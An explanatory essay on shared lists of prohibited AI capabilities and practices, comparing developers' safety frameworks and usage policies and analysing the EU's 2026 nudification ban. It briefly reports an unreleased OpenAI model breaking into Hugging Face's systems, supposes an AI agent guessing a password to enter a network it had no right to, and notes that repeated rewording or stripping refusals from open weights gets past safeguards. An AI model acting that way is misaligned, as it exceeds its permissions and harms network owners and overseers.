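# Shared lists of prohibited AI capabilities and practices

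## What a shared list is, and the argument for having one

A shared list of prohibited AI capabilities and practices is one set of prohibitions that applies to several AI companies. No such list binds AI companies everywhere. Each company writes its own rules on what its models may do and what customers may do with them, and the rules differ. Some governments have banned particular uses of AI within their borders, as the European Union did in its AI Act, and the signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* have asked for an international agreement on limits. Regulators could work with professional bodies, such as medical or engineering associations, to write one list that replaces some of these separate rules.

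### Who makes, sells and uses AI models

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is a model combined with other parts, such as a chat window and a filter for harmful requests. A *developer* is an organisation that trains a model or puts a system on the market; EU law calls a company that does the latter a "provider". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts any organisation that designs, builds or adapts models or systems as a developer, so one product can have several. For example, if a large AI company trains a general-purpose model and a software firm uses it to build a tool for writing medical notes, both are developers. A hospital that buys the tool is a *deployer*, an organisation or professional that uses an AI system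 in its own work, and so is a doctor in private practice who subscribes to it.

Many developers keep their models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet, so they can monitor use, refuse requests or close accounts. Others publish *open weights*, which means anyone can download, run and alter the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves that term for fuller releases, since most developers of open-weight models don't release the training data or process. The same document describes open-weight release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. A prohibition that takes effect only after release therefore comes too late for the copies already downloaded.

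Developers now state their limits in two kinds of document. One is the *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy on testing its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and on what it will do when it finds them. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, whether or not anyone uses it that way. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish a framework, and twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025. In a framework, the developer sets a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and promises to tighten security, restrict access or stop if tests show that a model has reached it. The same company writes the threshold, usually runs the tests and decides how much remaining risk is acceptable. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues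 found no established mechanism for validating the decision about risk before a release.

An *acceptable use policy*, by contrast, contains the contract terms that tell a model's users what they may not do with it. Klyman (2024) explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that a developer makes these terms binding by writing them into its terms of service or the model's copyright licence, and can then limit or ban an account that breaks them. A model card, the information sheet that comes with many models, may also list unsuitable uses, but it is not a contract. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. The developers alone decided what was acceptable, and they rarely disclosed how they enforced their decisions.

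After a model's weights are openly released, the contract is often the only remaining way to control its use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the terms that come with such models. Breaching the policy for Meta's Llama 4 ends the user's right to the model, but the file stays on the user's disk.

### What counts as a shared list

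A *shared list* is a single set of prohibitions that applies to several developers or deployers, whoever sets it and whether or not it is law. Each item on it is an *entry*, and a complete entry has a definition of what it forbids, any exceptions, and a test for whether someone has breached it. For example, an entry might forbid companies from offering the public a chatbot that claims to be human, except in stories and role-play that the user has asked for. To test for a breach, assessors might sincerely ask the chatbot, in fifty different ways, whether it is a person.

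Most proposals treat the list as a *floor*, a minimum that every firm must meet and any firm may exceed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines harmonization as a common minimum plus a shared way of measuring whether a company has met it, with stricter company rules still allowed. The shared measurement matters as much as the minimum, because two companies that promise the same thing but check it with different private tests have not accepted the same rule.

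A *red line* is a limit with no exceptions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the website of the OECD's AI policy observatory, divides red lines into limits on how people use AI, which bind deployers and users, and limits on how AI systems behave, which bind developers. A shared list can contain red lines, but not every entry has to be one. The chatbot entry above is not a red line because it makes an exception for role-play.

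A shared list of prohibitions differs from ethical principles, technical standards and licences, which also apply to many companies at once. A principle such as "AI should be transparent" states a value but leaves each company to work out what it requires, so two firms can sign it in good faith and treat the same chatbot differently. A technical standard describes how to do or measure something, for example how to choose test questions and score the replies. A company can follow that procedure exactly and score badly without breaking any rule, unless a separate rule sets a minimum score. Under licensing, an authority decides in advance who may train a model or run a service and can withdraw that permission, whereas a prohibition applies to people with and without a licence.

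A government would probably combine a shared list with standards and licensing. An entry on the list could take its test from a standard, and a licensing authority could withdraw the licence of a company that breached the entry. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* distinguish the prohibitions from the licensing, audits and penalties that national governments would use to enforce them.

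### The argument in five premises

The first argument for a common list is that a developer achieves little by refusing a dangerous request if the person can get the same help from a competitor. The companies accept this. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem", and they cite Google DeepMind's acknowledgement that its framework protects society only if other relevant organisations offer similar protection.

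Competition can make matters worse. Outsiders can hardly compare the companies' thresholds, so a company with a weak one can release a model sooner and still claim to be as careful as its rivals. The rivals then come under pressure to weaken their own thresholds, which economists and policy writers call a race to the bottom. A common minimum would remove the advantage of going below it, but only once some body can impose consequences, according to Anterola and colleagues.

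In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers' rules differ in ways that let harm through.
2. Regulators and experts agree on a core of things to forbid.
3. Drafters can write entries so that two assessors, working separately, reach the same verdict on the same case.
4. Somebody can find breaches and punish them.
5. Firms do better by adopting the list and complying with it than by staying out.

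Therefore a shared list would make developers' policies more consistent and would reduce harm.

The argument depends on all five. Without agreement, there is nothing to write down. Without a reliable test, the companies would keep applying their own rules under a shared title. If nobody can detect a breach, compliance depends on goodwill. If companies benefit from staying out, the list will bind mainly those that were already careful. In their survey of ways to manage AI risk, Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have already found that red lines fall short on two of these points, consensus and enforceability.

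The claim that rules differ harmfully is also in tension with the claim that experts agree on what to forbid, because agreement is easiest to reach where the companies' rules already match. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) found that five large developers all forbade users to endanger children, but only two had a heading for weapons. A list of what every company already forbids would change little, and a longer one would have to include matters on which the companies, and perhaps the regulators, have not converged. The argument overcomes this difficulty if regulators and experts agree on more than the companies have written down. It may also do so if a common test shows that policies with the same headings differ in strictness, because there would then be differences for the list to correct even where the wording matches.

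### Why consistency is not the same as less harm

The conclusion makes one claim about consistency and another about effectiveness, and they need different evidence. Anyone can check consistency by comparing the companies' policies. Consistency can also come about without a regulator. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, used Meta's licence for Llama 2 and so had the same restrictions on use. Comparing licences can't show whether those restrictions stopped anyone from doing anything.

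Harm requires a different kind of measurement. For deliberate misuse, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from one route of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm that each success causes. The contribution of AI is the difference between this figure with AI assistance and without it, added up over all the routes. On this account a prohibition reduces harm if it brings down at least one of the three quantities and people do not make up the difference with another company's model.

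An invented example shows that making developers' rules consistent doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Suppose three developers each receive 1,000 harmful requests a month. Two of them answer 10 each and the third answers 200, for a total of 220. Regulators then make the third developer's rule the minimum standard. The total stays at 220 if the two stricter developers keep their own rules, but rises to 600 if they relax to the minimum, even though all three policies are then the same. Harm can also fall while the rules still differ. If only the third developer improves and answers 50 requests, the total drops to 70.

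A shared list may settle at a low common level, because the least demanding rule is the easiest for everyone to accept. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" among states, and see this as an advantage because it makes agreement feasible. Anterola and colleagues followed the same logic when they drafted a common threshold for automated AI research, in which AI models do the work of producing better AI models. Anthropic's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress, or two years' worth in one year. OpenAI's was progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, both thresholds amount to twelve months of extra progress ((2 − 1) × 12 and (5 − 1) × 3). But OpenAI's requires that progress in a quarter of the time, so it takes a more capable model to reach it. Anterola and colleagues chose OpenAI's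 version, as five times the trend for at least three months, because it was less demanding.

They then applied it to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. On an index that combines many capability tests, Anthropic's models had improved by about 43.6 points a year since the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which is 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4. If that pace lasted a year and came from automation, it would meet Anthropic's own threshold but fall well short of the common threshold of five times the trend.

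A common threshold could still be useful. Anthropic could keep its stricter rule, and even an undemanding figure would give outsiders something to calculate and compare across companies. Google DeepMind's current wording refers only to progress "substantially accelerating" and gives no number. Whether the threshold reduced harm would depend on whether it made the laxer companies stricter and whether the stricter ones kept their stricter rules.

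### What would count against each premise

The claim that differences between developers' rules allow harm would be weakened if people obtained harmful help as often from the companies with the strictest policies as from those with the loosest. Agreement on a core set of prohibitions would prove shallow if regulators and professional bodies accepted a heading such as "manipulation" but disagreed about most of the cases under it. The claim that drafters can write testable prohibitions would be weakened if trained assessors often reached different verdicts on the same system under the same entry. The premise that breaches can be found and punished would fail if most of them were discovered by accident, or if the people responsible were usually beyond the reach of any authority. The claim that firms do better by following the list would be false if companies that refused to join, or joined and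 secretly cheated, released their models sooner and lost neither customers nor access to markets.

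## How far developers' own rules differ

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to write a framework setting out the "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" (quoted by Anterola and colleagues) would be intolerable without further safeguards. The companies did not agree on what the frameworks should require, and each chose its own thresholds, usually with little justification.

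Later laws required some companies to have frameworks but let each set its own thresholds, even ones that no other company shares. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which a company can sign to show that it complies with the AI Act, calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

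### What twelve frameworks contain

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) records which of nine elements each company's policy contains.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 | none |
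| Internal or external oversight | 12 | none |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 | none |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
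| Tests meant to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all nine, while Cohere lacked five. The companies also addressed different dangers. Nearly all covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Cohere wrote about malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA included manipulation, which OpenAI left out of its main framework.

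METR recorded whether an element was present, so two very different thresholds count the same in its table. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world that has no generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate threshold for novel weapons, for which it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model no better than a good 2023 chatbot could count as a real help compared with the tools of 2021 but as no help compared with the chatbots of 2023.

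Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, went further and graded twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on established risk management practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The graders published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 grades.

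Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and her co-authors then calculated that a company that adopted the highest-scoring company's practices on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Different companies have the best rules on different criteria. If one company led on every criterion, the combined score would equal that company's own score of 34%, but it is 20 points higher. The gap between the median and combined scores was widest on responsibility inside the company, where the median was 20% and the combined score was 75%. For example, only Anthropic gave any detail about an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

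A shared list could therefore require much more than most companies now promise without introducing anything new. It would not necessarily change what they do, since the graders scored documents and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The absolute scores are low partly because the benchmark is based on practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop.

In the same grading, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most left important decisions open with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

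### One model under three cyber policies

The thresholds for cyberattacks show how much the wording can matter. Anterola and colleagues compare the texts of three companies. In the table, a zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its maker does not yet know about, and a hardened target is one with good defences.

| Company and version | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None |
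| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High level | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
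| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), Critical level | The model, with tools and no human help, produces working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from "only a high-level desired goal" |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add. An evaluator could check whether a model meets OpenAI's thresholds by giving it a well-defended test network and watching whether it gets in. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold also requires estimating the expected harm with and without the model.

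Suppose a new model can break into a typical small business's network from start to finish with no human help, and criminals would use it for 2,000 extra attempts a year. If one in ten succeeded and each success cost the victim $50,000, the extra harm would be 2,000 × 0.1 × $50,000, or $10 million a year. The model meets OpenAI's High level because it automates whole operations against reasonably defended targets. It probably doesn't meet Google DeepMind's threshold. The company doesn't say how much harm counts as "severe", but $10 million is only 0.002% of the roughly $500 billion that cybercrime costs worldwide each year, according to an estimate that Anterola's team uses. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

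Now suppose the criminals use the same model to attack hospitals and factories with similar defences, and each successful attack does $10 million of harm. The extra harm rises to $2 billion a year, and Google DeepMind might well decide that its threshold applies. OpenAI's conclusion is the same in both cases because the model's abilities have not changed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not state a point at which a test result for cyberattack abilities obliges the company to add safeguards. An earlier version described dangerous cyber abilities but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. The company still tests its models for these abilities, and it has a separate usage policy and documents for its legal duties.

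The companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its High level, and during development as well for one at its Critical level, even if it never intends to release that model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires the company to protect the model against theft during development. For misuse risks, however, Google does not have to decide that its other safeguards are good enough until it wants to release the model outside the company.

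This difference has already had practical effects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI had imposed its strictest security on work with Astra and had put much of it on hold until staff could move it to better-protected computers. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. Anterola's team found no equivalent level at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Either company could have taken the same precautions with a similar model, but neither had a higher cyber level that would have triggered them.

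### The versions in force in December 2026

Companies revise these documents so often that comparisons soon become outdated. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the February version was a major rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now separates the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to take the recommended measures unilaterally. The newest version, 3.4, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. The METR comparison and the 2025 grading both came before the February rewrite, so their assessments of Anthropic are out of date.

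Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, added a lower tier, called a tracked capability level, for risks that are significant but less than severe. This tier applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to automated AI research and misalignment, but not yet to cyberattacks, which have only the critical level.

OpenAI promised in August to "evolve" its framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The title refers to a July incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI still used its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April 2025, to classify Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, described new practices, including safety cases, which are structured arguments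 that a system's risk is acceptable, and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. Its second cyber tier repeats most of the High level in the older document but adds that the model must give substantial help "to small organizations". A model that helped only large criminal groups could therefore reach the High level but miss the matching tier. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the older one sets out the company's own approach and can go beyond the law.

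The legal document also covers manipulation and loss of control, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not track as separate categories. OpenAI covered them in a document written for regulators, which somewhat supports the idea that a common rule can make companies' policies more alike. The effect on OpenAI's conduct is less clear, since it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no detailed tiers for it.

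### Rules for users

The evidence on acceptable use policies is older and more limited. The 127 restrictions that Klyman counted in 2024 may reflect real disagreement or only different ways of dividing up the same subject. For example, one policy might ban "weapons" while another lists explosives, guns and nerve agents separately. A researcher first needs a common set of categories to compare the policies.

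In 2024, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues built a taxonomy of AI risks called AIR 2024. They sorted the risks in sixteen company policies and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China into 314 categories. These fall under four broad headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. Researchers can use the taxonomy to check whether two companies forbid the same thing in different words, but it does not specify which of the 314 risks a shared list should prohibit.

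The later comparison by Davidson and colleagues covered only five developers. It found that some policies had no heading for weapons, but this is weak evidence of permissive rules, because a company may still forbid customers to build weapons under a general ban on illegal or dangerous activity.

Similar wording is weak evidence of similar treatment. Two companies can both ban help with fraud, but one may block a suspicious request while the other answers it and reviews the account a week later. The evidence so far that developers' rules differ is strong for frameworks and partial for acceptable use policies. Whether the differences allow harm depends on how would-be misusers behave.

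### When a difference lets harm through

Imagine that a man wants help with a crime and can ask the models of five developers. He needs only one of them to help. If each model's decision is independent of the others, his chance of success is

1 − (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅)

where each r is the share of such requests that one model refuses. Suppose four models refuse 99% of the time and the fifth refuses 50%. His chance is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.5), or about 52%. If all five refuse 99% of the time, it falls to about 5%.

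Almost all of his chance of success comes from the fifth developer. If the four strict developers improved to 100%, he would still succeed half the time. If they changed nothing and the fifth developer improved from 50% to 90%, his chance would fall to about 14%. A shared minimum therefore does much more good here than further effort by the companies that are already careful, as long as the fifth developer accepts it and the others do not relax.

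Refusals are not fully independent in practice, because one way of disguising the request may work on several models. In the extreme case, any request that gets past a strict model also gets past every laxer one, so the man's chance of success is his chance with the most permissive model. That is 50% with the lax developer and 1% if all five refuse 99% of the time. The lax developer is the main problem whether refusals are independent or overlap completely.

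If he can reword his request ten times for each of the five strict models, and each attempt is independent, his chance of success rises from 5% to about 40%. A common refusal rate would therefore not stop him unless the developers also noticed the repeated attempts and closed his accounts. If one of the five models has open weights, he can download it and remove its refusals, and the rules for the other four would not prevent him from misusing it.

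A permissive model adds little to the danger if it can give an attacker little help with breaking into networks, or only information he could find with a search engine. Differences between developers' rules matter most when the permissive developer's model is nearly as capable as the strict developers' models and the help is hard to get elsewhere.

Many harms do not involve people seeking out the most permissive developer. Suppose five companies sell chatbots that sometimes give dangerously wrong medical advice. Four of them together give 990,000 answers a month, of which one in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, for a total of 99. The fifth gives 10,000 answers, of which one in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, for a total of 10. Raising the fifth company to the standard of the others would remove nine of the 109 dangerous answers, while halving the error rate of the four large companies would remove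 about 50. For this kind of harm, a developer matters in proportion to its number of users. But when criminals can choose among developers, a small one with a capable and permissive model can make the precautions of much larger ones ineffective.

### The case for variety

Some of the differences are useful, because nobody yet knows the best way to test a model for dangerous capabilities, and companies that try different methods can learn from one another. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical test scores, while most other companies do not. Microsoft defends thresholds described in words because they are flexible while people are still working out how to assess the risks. If regulators had required every company to use the same test in 2024, and that test had turned out to be easy to pass by accident, every company would have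 made the same mistake.

The grading of frameworks offers some evidence for this argument. The combined score of 54% was possible only because companies had tried different things. Stelling and colleagues also point out that when one company commits to a measure, such as paying for outside audits, its rivals find it harder to claim that it is impractical.

Developers also need different rules because their products differ. A company that sells a protein design tool needs detailed rules on biological weapons and perhaps none on romantic role-play, while a company that sells companion chatbots needs the reverse. If a regulator gave both the same long list, each would spend time on tests irrelevant to its product.

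These arguments are strong for testing methods and for harms confined to one company's product, but much weaker for severe misuse, where someone refused by one developer can try another. If five developers try five different minimum standards for refusing help with biological weapons, a terrorist can use whichever model turns out to have the weakest, and the other developers may learn of the mistake only after the attack. Companies could still experiment safely if they all met the same minimum result, such as refusing a set share of dangerous requests, and were free to choose how to reach it.

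Companies also need to see one another's results to learn from the differences in their rules, and at present they often cannot. Stelling's team found that some companies had weakened their commitments without giving a clear reason, so outsiders could not tell whether those companies had learned something or just abandoned a standard. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a similar complaint from OpenAI. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, and said it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

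## What a prohibition can attach to

Regulators who want several developers to follow one rule first have to decide what the rule forbids. Suppose they want to stop criminals from using AI to break into hospital networks. They could forbid companies to release a model that can do this, or forbid people to use a model that way. They could require AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to stay out of networks they have no permission to enter. They could also forbid developers to train models by letting them practise on real hospital networks. Each rule binds different people, and an inspector would need different evidence to show that someone had broken it.

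### Capabilities, practices, behaviours and development

| Object | Definition | Example entry | Who can breach it | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A result that a model is able to produce under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way | No developer may offer the public a model that can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help | The developer | Tests on a copy of such a network, with the model's refusals switched off |
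| Practice | Something a person or organisation does with AI, such as selling or using it for a certain purpose | No one may use AI to enter a hospital's network without the hospital's permission | Users, deployers, and developers that sell a tool for the purpose | Account logs, advertisements, payments, traces on the hospital's computers |
| Behaviour | Something an AI system does while it is running, whether or not a person asked for it | An AI agent must not enter a network that its operator has no right to enter | The developer or deployer that answers for the agent | Records of the agent's actions, tests in simulated networks |
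| Development activity | A step in building or changing a model | No developer may let a model direct its own further training without written authorisation from a safety authority | The developer and its staff | Training records, logs of computer use, testimony from staff |

The two kinds of red line in the essay on the OECD's website correspond to practices and behaviours, and leave out capabilities and development.

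Whether a model has a capability depends on how hard the assessor tries to find it. A model may fail to get into a test network when an assessor asks once, and succeed when the assessor gives it hacking tools, a day to work and a hundred attempts. If the entry doesn't specify these conditions, each developer can choose a weak test. A developer can also breach a capability entry without knowing it, because training sometimes produces abilities that nobody planned.

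A rule against a practice applies however capable the model is. A criminal who uses a mediocre old model to break into a hospital breaches the rule, but developing a very capable model does not breach it if nobody misuses the model. The drawback is that evidence of a breach often appears only after the harm.

Practices and behaviours differ in whether a person meant the act to happen. Suppose a clinic tells an AI agent to find out why its booking system is slow, and the agent guesses a password and enters the supplier's network. The clinic asked for nothing illegal, so a rule against deliberate break-ins would probably not apply to it. A rule about the agent's behaviour would cover the break-in, but software can't pay a fine, so the drafters would have to decide whether the clinic or the developer is responsible.

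A rule about development can apply before there is a finished model to test. This matters when the danger arises inside the company, for example if a thief copies a half-trained model. The effect of the example entry depends on who gives the "authorisation". If the developer's own managers could give it, the rule would only stop staff from acting without their approval. Because a safety authority has to give it, the entry is close to a licensing requirement. The drafters would also have to define when a model "directs" its own training. An engineer who asks a model for code and reads every change before running it is still in charge, but one who lets the model choose and launch experiments overnight may not be.

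### Two hard cases

A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help a hospital's supplier repair its own product, or help a criminal exploit the same flaws. The two may type identical requests. A ban on the capability would stop both users, while a ban on breaking in would leave the supplier free to work. But the developer can't enforce the second ban by reading the request, because the difference between the users is whether they have permission to test the software.

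The developer can still influence who benefits by choosing when each group gets the model. Suppose the model can find 100 serious flaws in hospital software. If everyone gets it at once, criminals can look for all 100 while suppliers are still writing fixes. If suppliers get it two months earlier and hospitals install fixes for 80 of the flaws, criminals have only 20 left to find. Under a ban on the capability, all 100 would remain until somebody found them another way, perhaps with a model from a country that had not accepted the ban. For this kind of capability, a rule about release conditions probably prevents more harm than a ban.

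The other hard case is a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to. An assessor who switches off the refusals to measure what the model can do will find that it breaches an entry prohibiting the capability. An assessor who leaves the refusals on and tries to get round them will find that it complies with an entry prohibiting the behaviour.

Which verdict matters depends on who holds the model. Refusals protect the public while the developer keeps the model on its own computers and nobody steals the file. If the weights are open, they don't, and the model is as dangerous as the test without refusals suggested. The same model could therefore be acceptable as an online service but not as a download. An entry that mentions only the capability or only the behaviour would be wrong for one of these two cases.

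### How the Grok images led to a ban

The European Union recently faced a similar choice over AI tools that make fake nude pictures of real people. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained the ability to edit pictures in late December 2025. iKNOW Politics' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* describes "an avalanche" of sexualised fake images of women and girls that users then made and shared on X. It reports that authorities opened investigations into X almost immediately, under the EU's law on online platforms and its data protection law.

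Europe therefore already had some law that might apply, but the AI Act's list of prohibited practices had no entry on such tools. *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 20 January 2026 that the EU's technology chief was open to adding one, and linked her comment to the outcry over Grok. Negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May. The ban began to apply on 2 December, about eleven months after Grok's editing feature appeared.

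The harm goes well beyond one chatbot. Euronews (2026) reports that women and girls make up 99% of the victims of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. It also mentions a study that linked threats to publish sexual images with higher odds of self-harm and suicide attempts.

Grok is a general chatbot, and its makers did not sell it as a tool for undressing people, so a ban on only purpose-built "nudification" apps would not have covered the episode that prompted it. The provisional deal already addressed this problem by covering systems made for the purpose, systems sold without reasonable safety measures, and deployers who use a system to make such images (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026).

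### What the EU text forbids

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5(1) of the AI Act, points (ba) and (bb), and two paragraphs that limit them, (1a) and (1b). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording. The regulation's introductory paragraphs, called recitals, explain the law and help courts interpret it but do not create duties themselves.

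Point (ba) covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, videos, audio "or similar material" showing the intimate parts of a real, identifiable adult or child, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. It bans placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service and using it, unless the person has freely and explicitly consented to that particular use of AI.

The recitals explain several of these words. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, not to the scene, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a politician even in an impossible setting, such as standing on the moon, but not a cartoon of her. Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover a picture of a colleague in a bikini that hides those parts, even if she did not consent to it and finds it humiliating. It therefore does not cover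 all the "sexualised" images that people complained about in the Grok episode.

Point (bb) applies to child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines it. It has no exception for consent. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish digital rights blog, notes that it applies even if the children are fictional. It does have an exception where national law recognises a defence for people acting legitimately, such as police investigating a crime. The recitals extend this exception to people who test whether a system complies with the ban. Without that extension, an assessor who got a system to produce a prohibited image might break the ban.

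Paragraph (1a) narrows both points for providers, which put systems on the market. They breach the ban in two situations, which can be written as

intended purpose, or (foreseeable and reproducible output, and inadequate safeguards)

A system meets the first condition if its provider intends it to make the prohibited material. The AI Act defines intended purpose by the information the provider supplies, including instructions and advertisements, so an inspector could often prove it from the provider's website.

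The alternative in brackets covers companies that had no such purpose. The system's design, training, abilities or features must make the prohibited output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". "Foreseeable" means that a sensible provider would have expected it. "Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again, although the article doesn't specify a number of successful attempts. The output must also be possible "without requiring significant technical modification". Rewording a request doesn't modify the system, but spending weeks retraining it on new pictures probably does.

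Even then, the provider breaches the ban only if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These must reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider notices or others report. On a plain reading, a company with a good filter that ignored every complaint would still be in breach. The recitals treat preventive measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and can be shown to prevent such output or reduce its likelihood enough. Examples include removing unsuitable pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering both requests and results. Because the state of the art improves, a filter that is adequate in 2026 may be inadequate in 2028 even if the law doesn't change.

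The rule for deployers is narrower, because they breach the ban only if they use a system *for the purpose* of making the prohibited material. If an advertising agency makes shoe advertisements with an image generator that has no filters, the generator's provider may be in breach, but the agency is not, even if the generator once produces a nude by accident. If an employee deliberately uses a well-protected generator to make a nude image from a colleague's photograph, the deployer may be in breach, but the provider is not.

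Alexandersson writes that private individuals, too, may no longer use AI for this purpose. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a note from an Irish law firm, disagrees, citing a separate article of the AI Act that exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities from deployers' duties. The law firm's reading is more convincing because it rests on a specific provision. On that reading, national criminal law would apply to a man who uses AI at home to undress a neighbour in a photograph, while the company that supplied the tool could still breach the AI Act.

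Paragraph (1b) exempts some edits to pictures that are already intimate. A system may brighten such a picture or change its background, but any change that exposes more of the person or alters the sexual activity counts as manipulation.

Of the four objects, this ban attaches to practices, because it forbids selling and using certain systems. For general tools, whether it applies depends on what the system can do and how well it is protected. William Fry stresses that capability alone does not trigger the ban, and under the recitals it should not prevent providers from developing the ability to generate images. In May, Euronews described the deal as stricter, reporting that it held developers of large models directly responsible if people used their systems to create such images. Under the final text, a provider with adequate safeguards is not in breach merely because one user got past them.

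### Three products under the test

A purpose-built undressing app is the easiest case. Its provider advertises it as removing clothes from photographs, so the purpose is plain and the quality of its filters doesn't matter. The provider's best defence would be consent. Under the recitals, a system intended to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. A box where the user ticks "I have permission" is unlikely to be enough, because the person in the photograph never sees it.

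If the provider renames the app "Swimwear Studio" and removes every mention of nudity from its website, but the app still produces nudes on request, the provider is still in breach because the output is foreseeable and reproducible and nothing prevents it. The rule for general tools therefore also stops makers of purpose-built tools from avoiding the prohibition by relabelling them.

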